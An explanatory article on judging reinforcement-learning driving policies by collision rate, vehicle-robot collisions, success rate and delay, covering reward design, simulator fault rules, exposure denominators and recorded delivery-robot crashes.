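# Judging learned driving policies by collisions, success and delay together

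## How learned driving policies are trained and tested

A driving policy is the rule that turns what a vehicle observes into its next action, such as braking or steering left. A learned policy uses a neural network as the rule, and training sets the network's weights. Some researchers add a safety framework, which is a training or control method meant to reduce collisions. To compare frameworks, they run the policies through many simulated trips and often measure the collision rate, collisions between vehicles and robots, the success rate and the average delay.

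Driving policies are mainly trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of human drivers, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as still the dominant method. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as most useful for refining a policy that can already drive, because it can train for long-range goals, such as safety margins, that are hard to capture in labelled examples.

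### One left turn

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Leng, Yu and colleagues trained a simulated car to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The car has to find a gap between up to ten other cars, which start at 6 to 10 metres per second.

Five times a second during training, the policy receives an *observation* containing the car's own position, speed and heading, its distance to the goal, and the relative positions and speeds of nearby cars. The policy then outputs an *action*, here an acceleration of up to 5 m/s² in either direction and a steering angle. The simulator moves everything forward a fraction of a second and returns a number called the *reward*. The policy gets +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, and smaller amounts at every step for behavior such as staying near the planned line and driving smoothly. Each attempt is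 an *episode*, which ends when the car arrives, collides, or reaches the 25-second limit.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Leng and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At five decisions a second, an arrival bonus of 100 is worth about 60 at the start of the trip if it comes after 10 seconds, and about 37 if it comes after 20. Discounting therefore favours a quick crossing even without an explicit penalty for delay.

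The sizes of the rewards for arriving and crashing also determine how much crash risk is worth taking to arrive, whether or not the person who set them intended this. Suppose only the two large terms count, +100 for arrival and −50 for a collision, and the car can either pull out into a gap with crash probability p or stay put for the whole episode. Pulling out has an expected score of 100(1 − p) − 50p, or 100 − 150p, and staying put scores zero. Pulling out therefore scores better whenever p is below two thirds, an alarmingly high risk for a left turn. Highway-env, the simulator that Leng and colleagues adapted, has its own junction task with different defaults. Its documentation, hosted by Farama, lists −5 for a collision and +1 for arrival, which lowers the threshold to one sixth. Neither threshold predicts an actual crash rate, since the smaller terms matter and a car can wait for a better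 gap.

The smaller terms can also encourage unsafe driving. On the left turn, the standard algorithms that Leng and colleagues used for comparison tended to drive fast. They attribute this to penalties that accumulate with every second on the road, so that rushing reduces the total. The basic form of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, averaged 12.3 m/s against a reference speed of 9 m/s and collided in 20.4% of test episodes. Leng and colleagues' method averaged 8.5 m/s and collided in 2.8%.

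How does a penalty at the moment of impact teach the policy anything about the decision three seconds earlier? Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, set out the bookkeeping for several algorithms. In the simplest to follow, deep Q-learning, the computer stores each step as a record of four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. A network Q estimates the total future score of each action in each state, and training pulls that estimate towards

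r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. A crash first lowers the estimate for the action immediately before it. On later passes the low value spreads back to the action before that, and eventually to the decision to pull out. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, though, the algorithm sometimes picks at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action that it never tries.

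### When the errors are crashes

Those random tries are harmless in a board game, but in a car some of them end in collisions, and training takes a great many. Xu and colleagues say that training usually requires millions of interactions, and that unconstrained trial and error is unacceptable on real roads. Even at Xie and Liu's very simple junction, with four other cars moving at constant speed, two of their algorithms took 2.5 million actions each. At a quarter of a second per action, that is about a week of continuous driving. Self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene and learn from encountering each other, can take billions of steps, according to Rowe and colleagues.

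Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained several algorithms in the MetaDrive simulator and counted collisions and other dangerous events during training. Two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, had about 45,000 and 7,900 such events in one million steps each. The researchers' own method, in which a human supervisor takes over when the situation looks dangerous, had about 32 in only 50,000 steps. These are rates of about 45, 8 and 0.6 per thousand steps, compared with about 0.5 for people driving in the same simulator.

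A few groups have run reinforcement learning on real vehicles, always with a human ready to take over. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the speed passed 10 km/h. Li and colleagues trained a vehicle in under three hours on campus roads, among pedestrians and cyclists. Human supervisors kept early mistakes from becoming crashes. Some researchers now report safety during learning as a separate measure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, gives the share of training episodes without a collision. The four metrics usually describe only the finished policy, so a framework can score well on them even if its policy crashed often during training.

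The literature uses "safety-critical" in two senses. A task is safety-critical if errors in it can injure people, which is true of all driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) defines a safety-critical *scenario* more narrowly, as a situation where safety is compromised and the vehicle has to act to avoid a catastrophe. Such situations are rare. The paper describes real-world driving datasets as almost entirely uneventful, so a policy can do well on average over ordinary traffic and still fail in the few dangerous seconds. This is one reason to test policies at crowded junctions without traffic lights.

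### Closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to test a policy, called open-loop testing, is to show it recorded scenes and measure how far its choices differ from the human driver's. The recording does not change in response to the policy's choices, so a small steering error at one moment has no effect on the next. In closed-loop testing, the policy's action changes what it observes next. If it drifts ten centimetres to the left, it makes its next decision from that position, and small errors can compound into a crash.

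Open-loop results only partly predict closed-loop results. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of a driving model both ways. Two open-loop error measures that earlier work had singled out as good predictors correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, a composite of progress and infractions from the closed-loop runs. An improved measure that Aich and colleagues proposed reached 0.69. Collisions, arrivals and delays depend on how the policy's actions play out, so they have to be measured in closed-loop runs rather than from recordings.

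Most of the studies discussed below use one of three simulators. CARLA models a city in three dimensions, with vehicle physics and simulated cameras and laser scanners. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) simulates thousands of vehicles moving through a road network, without the scenery. The third, highway-env, is a small program with short tasks such as merging or crossing a junction. It shows the loop in its simplest form. According to Farama's documentation, the learner's car carries out its action, all other vehicles follow their default behaviour until the next decision, and the program returns a new observation and a reward. Researchers can adjust even a named task, so two papers that report results for "the highway-env intersection" can have set quite different problems. The standard junction in Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* offers three actions (slower,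 idle, faster) and no steering, whereas Leng and colleagues had their car steer.

The weak point of these simulated tests is the behavior of the other vehicles, which partly determines the crash count. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators, including CARLA and SUMO, typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. Replayed cars do not brake for anyone, so the learned policy reacts to them but they do not react to it. Cars that follow rules can yield more readily than real drivers. In the left-turn study, the surrounding cars looked two seconds ahead and gave way, by road priority, to any vehicle they might hit, which drivers at a real junction can't be relied on to do. In Xie and Liu's study, the surrounding cars never reacted at all.

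### Two meanings of "mixed traffic"

Most traffic engineers use "mixed traffic" to mean automated and human-driven cars on the same roads. Rahmani and colleagues use the term this way, as does Fan (2025) in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Fan simulated a SUMO network of 14 junctions with roughly 6,000 to 8,000 cars. Song and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections*, use the term for automated cars sharing a junction with delivery robots. The cars reach 50 km/h, the robots follow fixed paths at 5 km/h or less, and there are no human drivers.

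The vocabulary makes this worse because Fan calls the automated cars "robot vehicles". A reader of both papers could easily mistake a crash between a human-driven car and an automated car for a vehicle-robot collision in Song and Zhang's sense, which involves a delivery robot. Below, "robot" always means a small mobile machine such as a delivery robot, never an automated car.

### The four metrics

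Training already produces a score, so why not rank policies by their total reward? Xie and Liu's results show the problem. One of their algorithms earned a better average reward than another and yet crashed slightly more often, 26 times against 20 in 20,000 test runs. Crashes were so rare that the average hardly registered them. Reward totals also depend on weights that each research team picks for itself. Hence the separate counts:

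- **Collision rate:** collisions divided by a stated unit of exposure, such as episodes, vehicles or kilometres.
- **Vehicle-robot collisions:** the subset of those collisions in which a car and a robot hit each other.
- **Success rate:** the share of episodes in which the vehicle reaches its goal within the time limit and without a collision.
- **Average delay:** the mean travel time beyond what the same trip would take on an empty road.

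Song and Zhang report all four side by side but don't define delay. Individual papers also depart from these definitions in other ways. If no episode counts as both a collision and an arrival, the collision and success rates determine a fifth number, the unfinished rate, which is the share of episodes that end in neither. Leng and colleagues call it the frozen rate and compute it as one minus the collision rate minus the success rate.

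Collision rates alone can make a policy look good even if it never reaches its destination. In tests by Li and colleagues, the policy with the fewest crashes simply imitated human driving. It averaged 0.12 crashes per episode, compared with 0.39 for the human demonstrators, but it never reached the destination, while the humans did in 97% of episodes. Its average reward was 59, compared with 378 for the humans. The low reward could mean that the car stalled or that it ran off the road early.

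In a milder, invented example of the same thing, a bold policy and a timid one each attempt 100 left turns at a junction that delivery robots also cross.

| | Bold policy | Timid policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 8 | 3 |
| Of these, with a robot | 3 | 1 |
| Arrivals without a collision | 90 | 30 |
| Unfinished trips | 2 | 67 |
| Average delay on completed trips | 4 s | 11 s |

The timid policy collides on 3% of trips, compared with 8% for the bold policy, but it also leaves two thirds of its passengers stuck at the junction. It crashes slightly more often per arrival, with one crash for every 10 arrivals compared with one for every 11 under the bold policy.

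## What a collision rate counts and what a low one can hide

Researchers differ in how they count collisions and exposure, so a 2% collision rate in one paper can describe quite different driving from the same rate in another.

### What counts as contact

Most simulators treat a vehicle as a rectangle seen from above. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) explains that in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities, a collision happens when the tested car's rectangle overlaps another road user's. The overlap counts as one event however long it lasts, according to *LLM-Assist* (2024). Waymax, another simulator, uses a coarser measure, which *V-Max* (2025) describes as a yes-or-no flag for the whole scenario, so a car that hits three others gets the same mark as a car that hits one.

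Small programming choices also change the collision rate. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the code that several research groups used to check planned paths for collisions. The code kept the rectangle representing the car pointing in its starting direction even while the car turned, which produced false collisions and missed real ones. It also checked each path every half second and averaged the results, so a crash at the last of six checks on a three-second path counted as one sixth of a collision. They changed the rule so that contact at any check counts as one whole collision.

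Even with perfect detection, a collision count does not distinguish a tap from a wreck. In tests from *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), an earlier policy, VLM-RL, had the fewest collisions per episode, 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the paper's own policy. But VLM-RL was moving at 4.59 km/h on average when it hit something, and the paper's policy at 0.69 km/h. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so at those averages a VLM-RL collision involves about 44 times as much energy. The paper calls the faster impacts "violent", which seems strong for walking pace, but its own policy probably did less damage despite colliding more often.

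### Leaving the road

A collision rate that covers only road users doesn't count it when a car swerves onto the pavement to avoid another car. Li, Yu and colleagues found a case of this in UniAD, a driving model with an optional final step that shifts the planned path away from other vehicles. Switching that step on reduced the share of planned paths that hit another road user from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share that hit a curb from 1.72% to 7.83%. The step would look like a safety improvement if only collisions with road users were counted. The tests were open-loop, so these figures describe planned paths rather than actual drives.

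nuPlan records departures from the road separately. So does NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the policy sees the scene once and commits to a four-second plan. In NAVSIM, according to *FlowR2A* (2026), the car fails the check if any corner of its rectangle lies outside the drivable area at any moment.

A car can also do well on such a check by staying put. When Li, Yu and colleagues set the speed input of a driving model called VAD to zero, it planned almost no movement. Curb hits halved, from 2.47% to 1.23%, but collisions with other road users rose from 0.33% to 7.98%, presumably because the recorded traffic drove through the spot where the car now stood.

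### Whose fault it was

Recorded vehicles can't brake to avoid the tested car, so nuPlan penalises only collisions that the tested car could have caused. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes the benchmark, lists three kinds: hitting a stopped road user, hitting one in front, and hitting one in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. The car is not penalised when another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the score for the scenario to zero, and one with a traffic cone or similar object halves it.

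*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) gives exact thresholds for applying these rules in BehaviorBench, a benchmark that follows nuPlan's approach. The tested car counts as stationary below 0.1 m/s. Another vehicle is "ahead" if it lies within a 60-degree cone in front of the car and "behind" if it lies within a 30-degree sector at the rear. Contact from the side or rear counts as the car's fault only during a lane change, defined as overlapping at least two lanes and having drifted sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts as the car's fault, even though pedestrians and cyclists in this simulator follow recorded paths and can move straight into the car.

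Whether a collision counts as the car's fault depends on the rules used. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports results under the default rules of the AlpaSim simulator, which count any collision at the car's front or side as the car's fault. The table applies four sets of rules to the same events.

| Event | Waymax (any overlap) | nuPlan | NAVSIM | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested car drives into a stopped car | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
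| Another car hits its side while it keeps to its lane | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Another car hits it from behind while it moves along its lane | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Another car hits it from behind while it stands still | Counts | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Fault rules are useful because they exclude collisions caused by flaws in the simulator. But they also exclude rear-end collisions that the policy causes by braking for no reason. *Towards learning-based planning* notes that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving.

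The rules for which collisions count may also affect which sensors seem useful. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a model with only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100, while two models with cameras on all sides scored 83.4 and 84.0. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, suggests that a rear view brings little benefit because certain collisions from behind do not count. It lists the at-fault logic as an area for improvement.

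### What the count is divided by

Xie and Liu's collision rate is the percentage of simulated trips (episodes) that end in a collision. Fan counts the vehicles involved in at least one collision and divides by all vehicles that "successfully departed from the network", so a crash between two cars adds two to the count. The denominator is slightly ambiguous, because the phrase sounds like vehicles that have left the network, but in SUMO a vehicle "departs" when it starts its trip.

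The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a brisk policy and a timid policy each control all the cars in a small road network for 100 runs of ten minutes. Under the timid policy, queues build up at the entrances, so fewer cars get in, and those that do travel less far. The figures are invented.

| | Brisk policy | Timid policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Vehicles that entered | 8,000 | 5,000 |
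| Kilometres driven | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Collisions | 40 | 30 |
| Collisions per run | **0.40** | **0.30** |
| Collisions per 1,000 vehicles | **5.0** | **6.0** |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | **3.3** | **6.0** |

The timid policy looks a quarter safer per run, a fifth more dangerous per vehicle and nearly twice as dangerous per kilometre. All three rates are correct, but a policy can lower its collisions per run by letting fewer cars in, which few people would call safety. Kilometres are usually the better measure of exposure because covering distance is close to the purpose of traffic, and reports on real fleets often use them. However, ten kilometres on an empty highway are much easier than ten kilometres of junctions, and a stationary car adds no kilometres even though other cars can still hit it. A rate per episode works well enough when every policy faces the same trips and nearly all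 trips finish.

### Runs that stop at the first crash

Distelzweig and colleagues end each run as soon as the tested car collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal, so a run can't contain a second collision. Ending a run at a crash is usually justified as realistic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that a real drive ends after a collision, and applies a similar rule during training when the penalty for a crash is large enough. Rowe and colleagues instead halt the offending car during training and leave it in the scene as an obstacle for everyone else.

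Stopping at the first crash compresses the differences between bad policies. Suppose that a policy crashes at random, on average h times per kilometre, on a route of L kilometres. The share of episodes with a crash is then

1 − e^(−hL).

On a one-kilometre route, policies with h = 0.02 and h = 0.04 crash in 2.0% and 3.9% of episodes, so the collision rate nearly doubles when h doubles. Policies with h = 1 and h = 2 crash in 63% and 86% of episodes, so the second policy's collision rate is only about a third higher even though it is twice as dangerous.

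One failure can also keep a later one from being counted. Under AlpaSim's rules, scoring stops at the first collision of any type or the first departure from the road. If a car leaves the road after three seconds, a collision it would have caused at five seconds is not counted. Similarly, if another vehicle hits the car from behind early in the scene, the run adds nothing to the at-fault count, even if the car would have caused a crash later. A low at-fault rate is therefore more convincing when reported with the share of runs that stopped early for other reasons.

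### Two perfect records

Two policies in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) never crashed in testing but drove very differently. Each had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, with a pedestrian, another car or both present. Each could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

Before training, Bouton and colleagues calculated P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision after taking action a in state s. The calculation starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the update

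P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

until the values settle. Here Pr(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action available there. During training and testing, the policy could choose only actions with a probability above 0.9999. If none qualified, it fell back on the safest action.

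Bouton and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations per policy. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to complete the turn.

| | One pedestrian | One car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among verified-safe actions | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
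| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Reinforcement learning among verified-safe actions | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

With one pedestrian, picking at random among the safe actions took more than four times as long as following the trained policy, but their collision rates were the same. When the other road user was a car, the trained safe policy took about 50% more steps than ordinary reinforcement learning, a delay that appears in the second column but not the first. A collision rate of zero still leaves some risk. The threshold of 0.9999 allows a crash in one turn out of 10,000, and Bouton and colleagues say that more simulations might produce crashes.

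The ordinary policies received +1 for completing the turn and a penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting position. As with the same two rewards in highway-env, crossing earns more on average than waiting when the crash risk is below one sixth. The ordinary policies in the table crashed in fewer than 1% of turns, so the car would have earned more reward by learning to cross as they did. It probably crashed in far more than one sixth of its early attempts, and so learned to stay put before it learned to cross.

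In newer work too, a low collision rate can hide stopping or slow driving. *ReBound* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method for fast driving that had the lowest collision rate on every course except a simulated laboratory track. A conventional planner collided less there because it stopped in front of walls. A stripped-down version of the learned method collided less often than a standard learned policy, but it learned to drive at 0.59 m/s, about half of walking speed.

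A near-zero collision rate can also depend on testing a policy with the same kind of drivers it trained with. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. Against copies of itself, whose driving it had learned, a policy trained with a simple reward had an at-fault collision rate close to zero. Against cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead, the rate was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily with further training.

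### Fourteen junctions judged by collisions alone

Fan evaluated a whole road network by its collision rate. Traffic lights control all vehicles at some of the 14 junctions, while at the rest, automated cars choose between "stop" and "go" once they are within 30 metres. Fan varied the number of junctions without lights from 4 to 12 and the share of automated cars from 20% to 80%, and evaluated the policies over 100 runs of 1,000 seconds.

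With 7,897 vehicles, 20% of them automated, 6.89% collided in the baseline network, compared with 1.58% when 12 junctions had no lights. With 80% automated, the figures were 2.82% and 0.60%. Even at 0.60%, about one vehicle in 170 crashes within 17 minutes, which would be catastrophic on real roads, so the differences between set-ups matter more than the rates themselves. Fan concludes that junctions controlled by automated cars are safer than junctions with lights. But a policy that often chooses "stop" could produce the same pattern. Fan's training reward depends on delay, yet the results include neither delay nor the number of vehicles that get through.

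Fan then cut the traffic to 5,911 vehicles. The collision rate fell in 13 of the 20 combinations of junction layout and automated share, and rose in the other seven. In the layout with 12 junctions without lights and 20% automated cars, it fell from 1.58% to 1.06%. If every vehicle entered the network, that means about 62 fewer vehicles in collisions and 1,986 fewer trips, or roughly 32 trips lost for each vehicle kept out of a collision. Someone judging by the collision rate alone would keep cutting traffic until the road was empty. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how severe the crashes are and what happens to the people who no longer travel.

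In a third experiment, Fan replaced every left turn with a straight crossing and kept the traffic at 7,897 vehicles. The collision rate fell in 14 of the 20 combinations. It rose in all four combinations that had 10 junctions without lights, in one case from 0.59% to 1.33%. Left turns cross the path of oncoming traffic, so removing them plausibly prevents crashes. But a driver who needs to go left must take another route, perhaps around the block, which adds distance, time and further junctions. The simulated cars instead went straight on to different destinations. Measuring delay and throughput for the original trips would show how much the safer turning rules slow traffic.

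### Near misses

Crashes are rare enough that many researchers also measure how close the vehicles came to one. *Time to collision* is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. For a car following another, it is simply

gap ÷ closing speed,

so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the gap is not closing, there is no collision to predict. In NAVSIM, as *FlowR2A* describes it, the program projects the car forward by up to one second at each moment. The car fails if any projection leads to a collision under the fault rules. nuPlan ignores most traffic behind the car in this calculation as well, so its near-miss score has much the same blind spot as its collision score.

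Policies with similar collision rates can differ in how often they have near misses. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a learned policy and a rule-based planner on interPlan, a set of difficult hand-made scenarios. The learned policy scored 90.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and the planner scored 91.25, but for keeping an acceptable time to collision, the learned policy scored 65 and the planner 90. The learned policy also got much further along its route, so it seems to have made progress by leaving smaller safety margins.

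*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and a second vehicle entering it, when both cross the same patch. It is measured from what happened, so it needs no assumption about future speeds. But it exists only when both vehicles get through, so it can't be calculated for a collision or for a standoff in which both wait.

Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognize then Resolve*, left collisions out when they compared four methods for coordinating automated and human-driven cars at a junction. With 70% automated cars, all four methods had a similar average post-encroachment time, which is the time between one car leaving the point where two paths cross and the other car reaching it. But their own method had a noticeably smaller share of encounters below 3 seconds, which they treat as dangerous.

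Leaving collisions out of an analysis of close calls can make a more dangerous method look safer. Suppose that 20 of 100 encounters are close calls. If ten of those become crashes and drop out of the analysis, the share of close calls falls from 20% to 11%, although the driving has become more dangerous. In this study the bias probably works against Fang and colleagues' method. All vehicles cleared the junction within 30 seconds and without a collision in 99% of its simulations, compared with 71% to 87% for the others, so at most 1% of its runs contained a collision. The comparison may have left out many of the other methods' worst encounters, and those methods still did worse.

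A car that never enters the junction has no near misses there, so near-miss measures don't reveal when a policy is too timid.

### Does timid driving cause rear-end crashes?

People often say that overcautious automated cars make other drivers more likely to run into them, and the mechanics are plausible. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, the one in front brakes, and the driver behind reacts after a time t and brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by v × t. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 15 metres, and anyone following more closely than that will hit the car in front. Slow, steady driving gives the driver behind plenty of warning, but braking for no visible reason is dangerous because that driver is likely to react late.

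Ordinary simulation is poorly suited to measuring how often other drivers would hit a hesitant car. Replayed cars don't brake in response to the tested car, so they hit it more often than people would. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model probably hit it less often, because the model has no reaction time and they adjust immediately to the gap ahead. nuPlan's fault rules also exclude most of these rear-end crashes from the score.

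Distelzweig and colleagues offer some evidence that cautious driving can increase collisions. They gave one trained network three sets of driving preferences and tested it among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The aggressive version crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic, but did not test that explanation separately. The cautious version put the same weight on avoiding collisions as the normal one, and differed mainly in having a much lower goal speed and more weight on comfort and lane-keeping. It is also unclear whether the extra crashes were rear-end hits. The benchmark's standard collision score leaves out most rear-end hits, so if this comparison used that score, most of the extra crashes were of another kind.

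On real roads, *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) identifies rear-end crashes as the frequent type of collision between automated and conventional vehicles, and intersection crashes as the severe type. The rear-end crashes may happen because automated cars brake in ways other drivers don't expect, or because of ordinary inattention by the drivers behind, in traffic with many stops. The study cannot separate these explanations because the cars' software was a black box, so it could not trace how they perceived the situation and decided what to do.

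The claim that caution causes rear-end crashes is therefore reasonable but unproven. A direct test would run one policy at several levels of caution, have simulated drivers with human reaction times follow its car, and count all rear-end collisions per kilometre, regardless of fault.

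## Collisions between vehicles and robots

A single collision rate gives a car hitting a delivery robot the same weight as a crash between two cars carrying people, so Song and Zhang report car-robot collisions separately for their simulated junction. They argue that a crash between two cars is an accident, whereas a crash with a car is a "catastrophic failure" for the robot.

A separate count also helps identify a policy's weaknesses. The robots in this simulation can't leave their paths or accelerate at more than 1 m/s². At its top speed of 5 km/h, a robot can stop within a metre, but it needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. A car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time, so a robot already in the lane mostly depends on the car to brake. A policy that has learned to deal with other cars, which can speed up and get out of the way, may still fail to brake in time for a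 robot. The total number of collisions might not show this.

### What the impact does

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, hits a stationary 50 kg robot and the two move on together. Physicists call this a perfectly inelastic collision. Momentum is conserved, so the speed afterwards is

1,500 × 13.9 ÷ (1,500 + 50) ≈ 13.4 m/s.

The robot's speed changes by 13.4 m/s almost instantly, while the car slows by about 0.45 m/s, less than it would lose in a tenth of a second of hard braking. The robot is probably wrecked. The car may need a new bumper, and its passengers would hardly feel the impact.

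If the car had instead hit another 1,500 kg car at rest, the speed of each would have changed by 6.9 m/s. The crash would have absorbed roughly 72 kilojoules, about 15 times the 4.7 kilojoules absorbed in the collision with the robot. Song and Zhang count vehicle-robot collisions among "the most severe outcomes". That is true for the robot, but at the same speed a crash between two cars is much more dangerous for the people inside them.

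The calculation doesn't account for who or what the car hit. A 75 kg pedestrian in the robot's place would undergo almost the same speed change, 13.2 m/s, and could die, whereas the robot can be replaced. The calculation also ends at impact, although the robot might then slide into someone on the pavement. It also leaves out anything the driver does to avoid the crash, which can hurt people too.

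### Recorded collisions, 2024 to 2026

In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), standing passengers fell and up to nine people were injured. The braking must have caused the falls, because hitting a 50 kg robot at 30 km/h slows a 12-tonne bus by only about 0.03 m/s, which is too little to knock anyone over.

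The two companies involved disagree about what happened next. Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian public broadcaster, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, said its data showed that the robot moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

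A simulator would record the Tallinn crash as one vehicle-robot collision. If the driver had braked just as hard half a second earlier and missed the robot, the simulator would have recorded no collision, though the same passengers might have fallen.

A Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024. AI Incident Database's *Incident 881* places the collision in West Hollywood. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what appears to be Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The exact date is redacted, but the city, month, manoeuvre and speed match this collision. The robot was crossing against a red hand signal and stopped partway. The Waymo car, which had a green light, began turning right into a different lane. The robot then moved again, and the front of the car hit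 it at 4 mph (6 km/h).

TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) adds that the car's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car braked hard before the impact. A human was supervising the robot remotely, as is standard when Serve's robots cross junctions. TechCrunch reported no damage to either machine, but Waymo told NHTSA that both were damaged.

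In Hollywood on 23 January 2026, an ambulance taking a patient to hospital collided with a robot operated by Coco, another delivery company. KABC's *Ambulance carrying patient crashes into food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026) puts the time at about 10:18 a.m. Nobody was hurt, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026), but a second ambulance had to complete the journey. City News Service's *Ambulance on way to hospital collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026) reported that the first stayed behind for the accident investigation. The patient was not in critical condition, but for someone who was, the delay could have mattered far more than the collision.

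Moscow has had at least two collisions between vehicles and delivery robots, both described in the Rossiyskaya Gazeta article *В Москве робот-доставщик впервые скрылся с места ДТП* (Бабкин, 2026). In August 2024 a car clipped a robot that was crossing a boulevard on a green light. In a video that circulated in July 2026, a robot hits a parked car, turns round and carries on along the pavement.

These cases are too few, and too dependent on news coverage, to give a collision rate. They also exclude people injured by robots when no car is involved. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, links delivery robots to a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The entry is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence, but a count of vehicle-robot collisions would miss any injury of this kind.

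### How to read a subset count

Researchers can report vehicle-robot collisions as a rate or as a share of all collisions. The two can move in opposite directions. If R is the number of vehicle-robot collisions and O the number of all others, the share is

R ÷ (R + O).

Vehicle-robot collisions make up a larger share of all collisions whenever other collisions fall by a larger percentage than they do. In Song and Zhang's tests, the vehicle-robot collision rate was 3.5% with action masking, which forbids any action predicted to cause a collision, and 2.9% with their own method. The share still rose from 49% to 60%, because other collisions fell by a larger percentage.

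Robots can be involved in a high share of car collisions even if the policy avoids them as well as it avoids cars. At its busiest, the simulated junction held 10 cars and 15 robots, which makes 150 possible car-robot pairs but only 45 pairs of cars. If every such pair were equally likely to collide, robots would be involved in 77% of the collisions that involve a car. With 30 robots, there would be twice as many car-robot pairs, and the expected number of car-robot collisions would double even if the policy drove no worse.

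The number of car-robot pairs is a crude measure of exposure because many cars and robots never come near each other. The number of encounters is a better measure. Researchers could count an encounter whenever a car and a robot would reach the same crossing point within five seconds of each other if neither braked. The figures below are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Car trips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
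| Encounters with robots | 400 | 200 |
| All collisions | 40 | 16 |
| Vehicle-robot collisions | 12 | 8 |
| Share of all collisions | 30% | 50% |
| Vehicle-robot collisions per 100 encounters | 3 | 4 |

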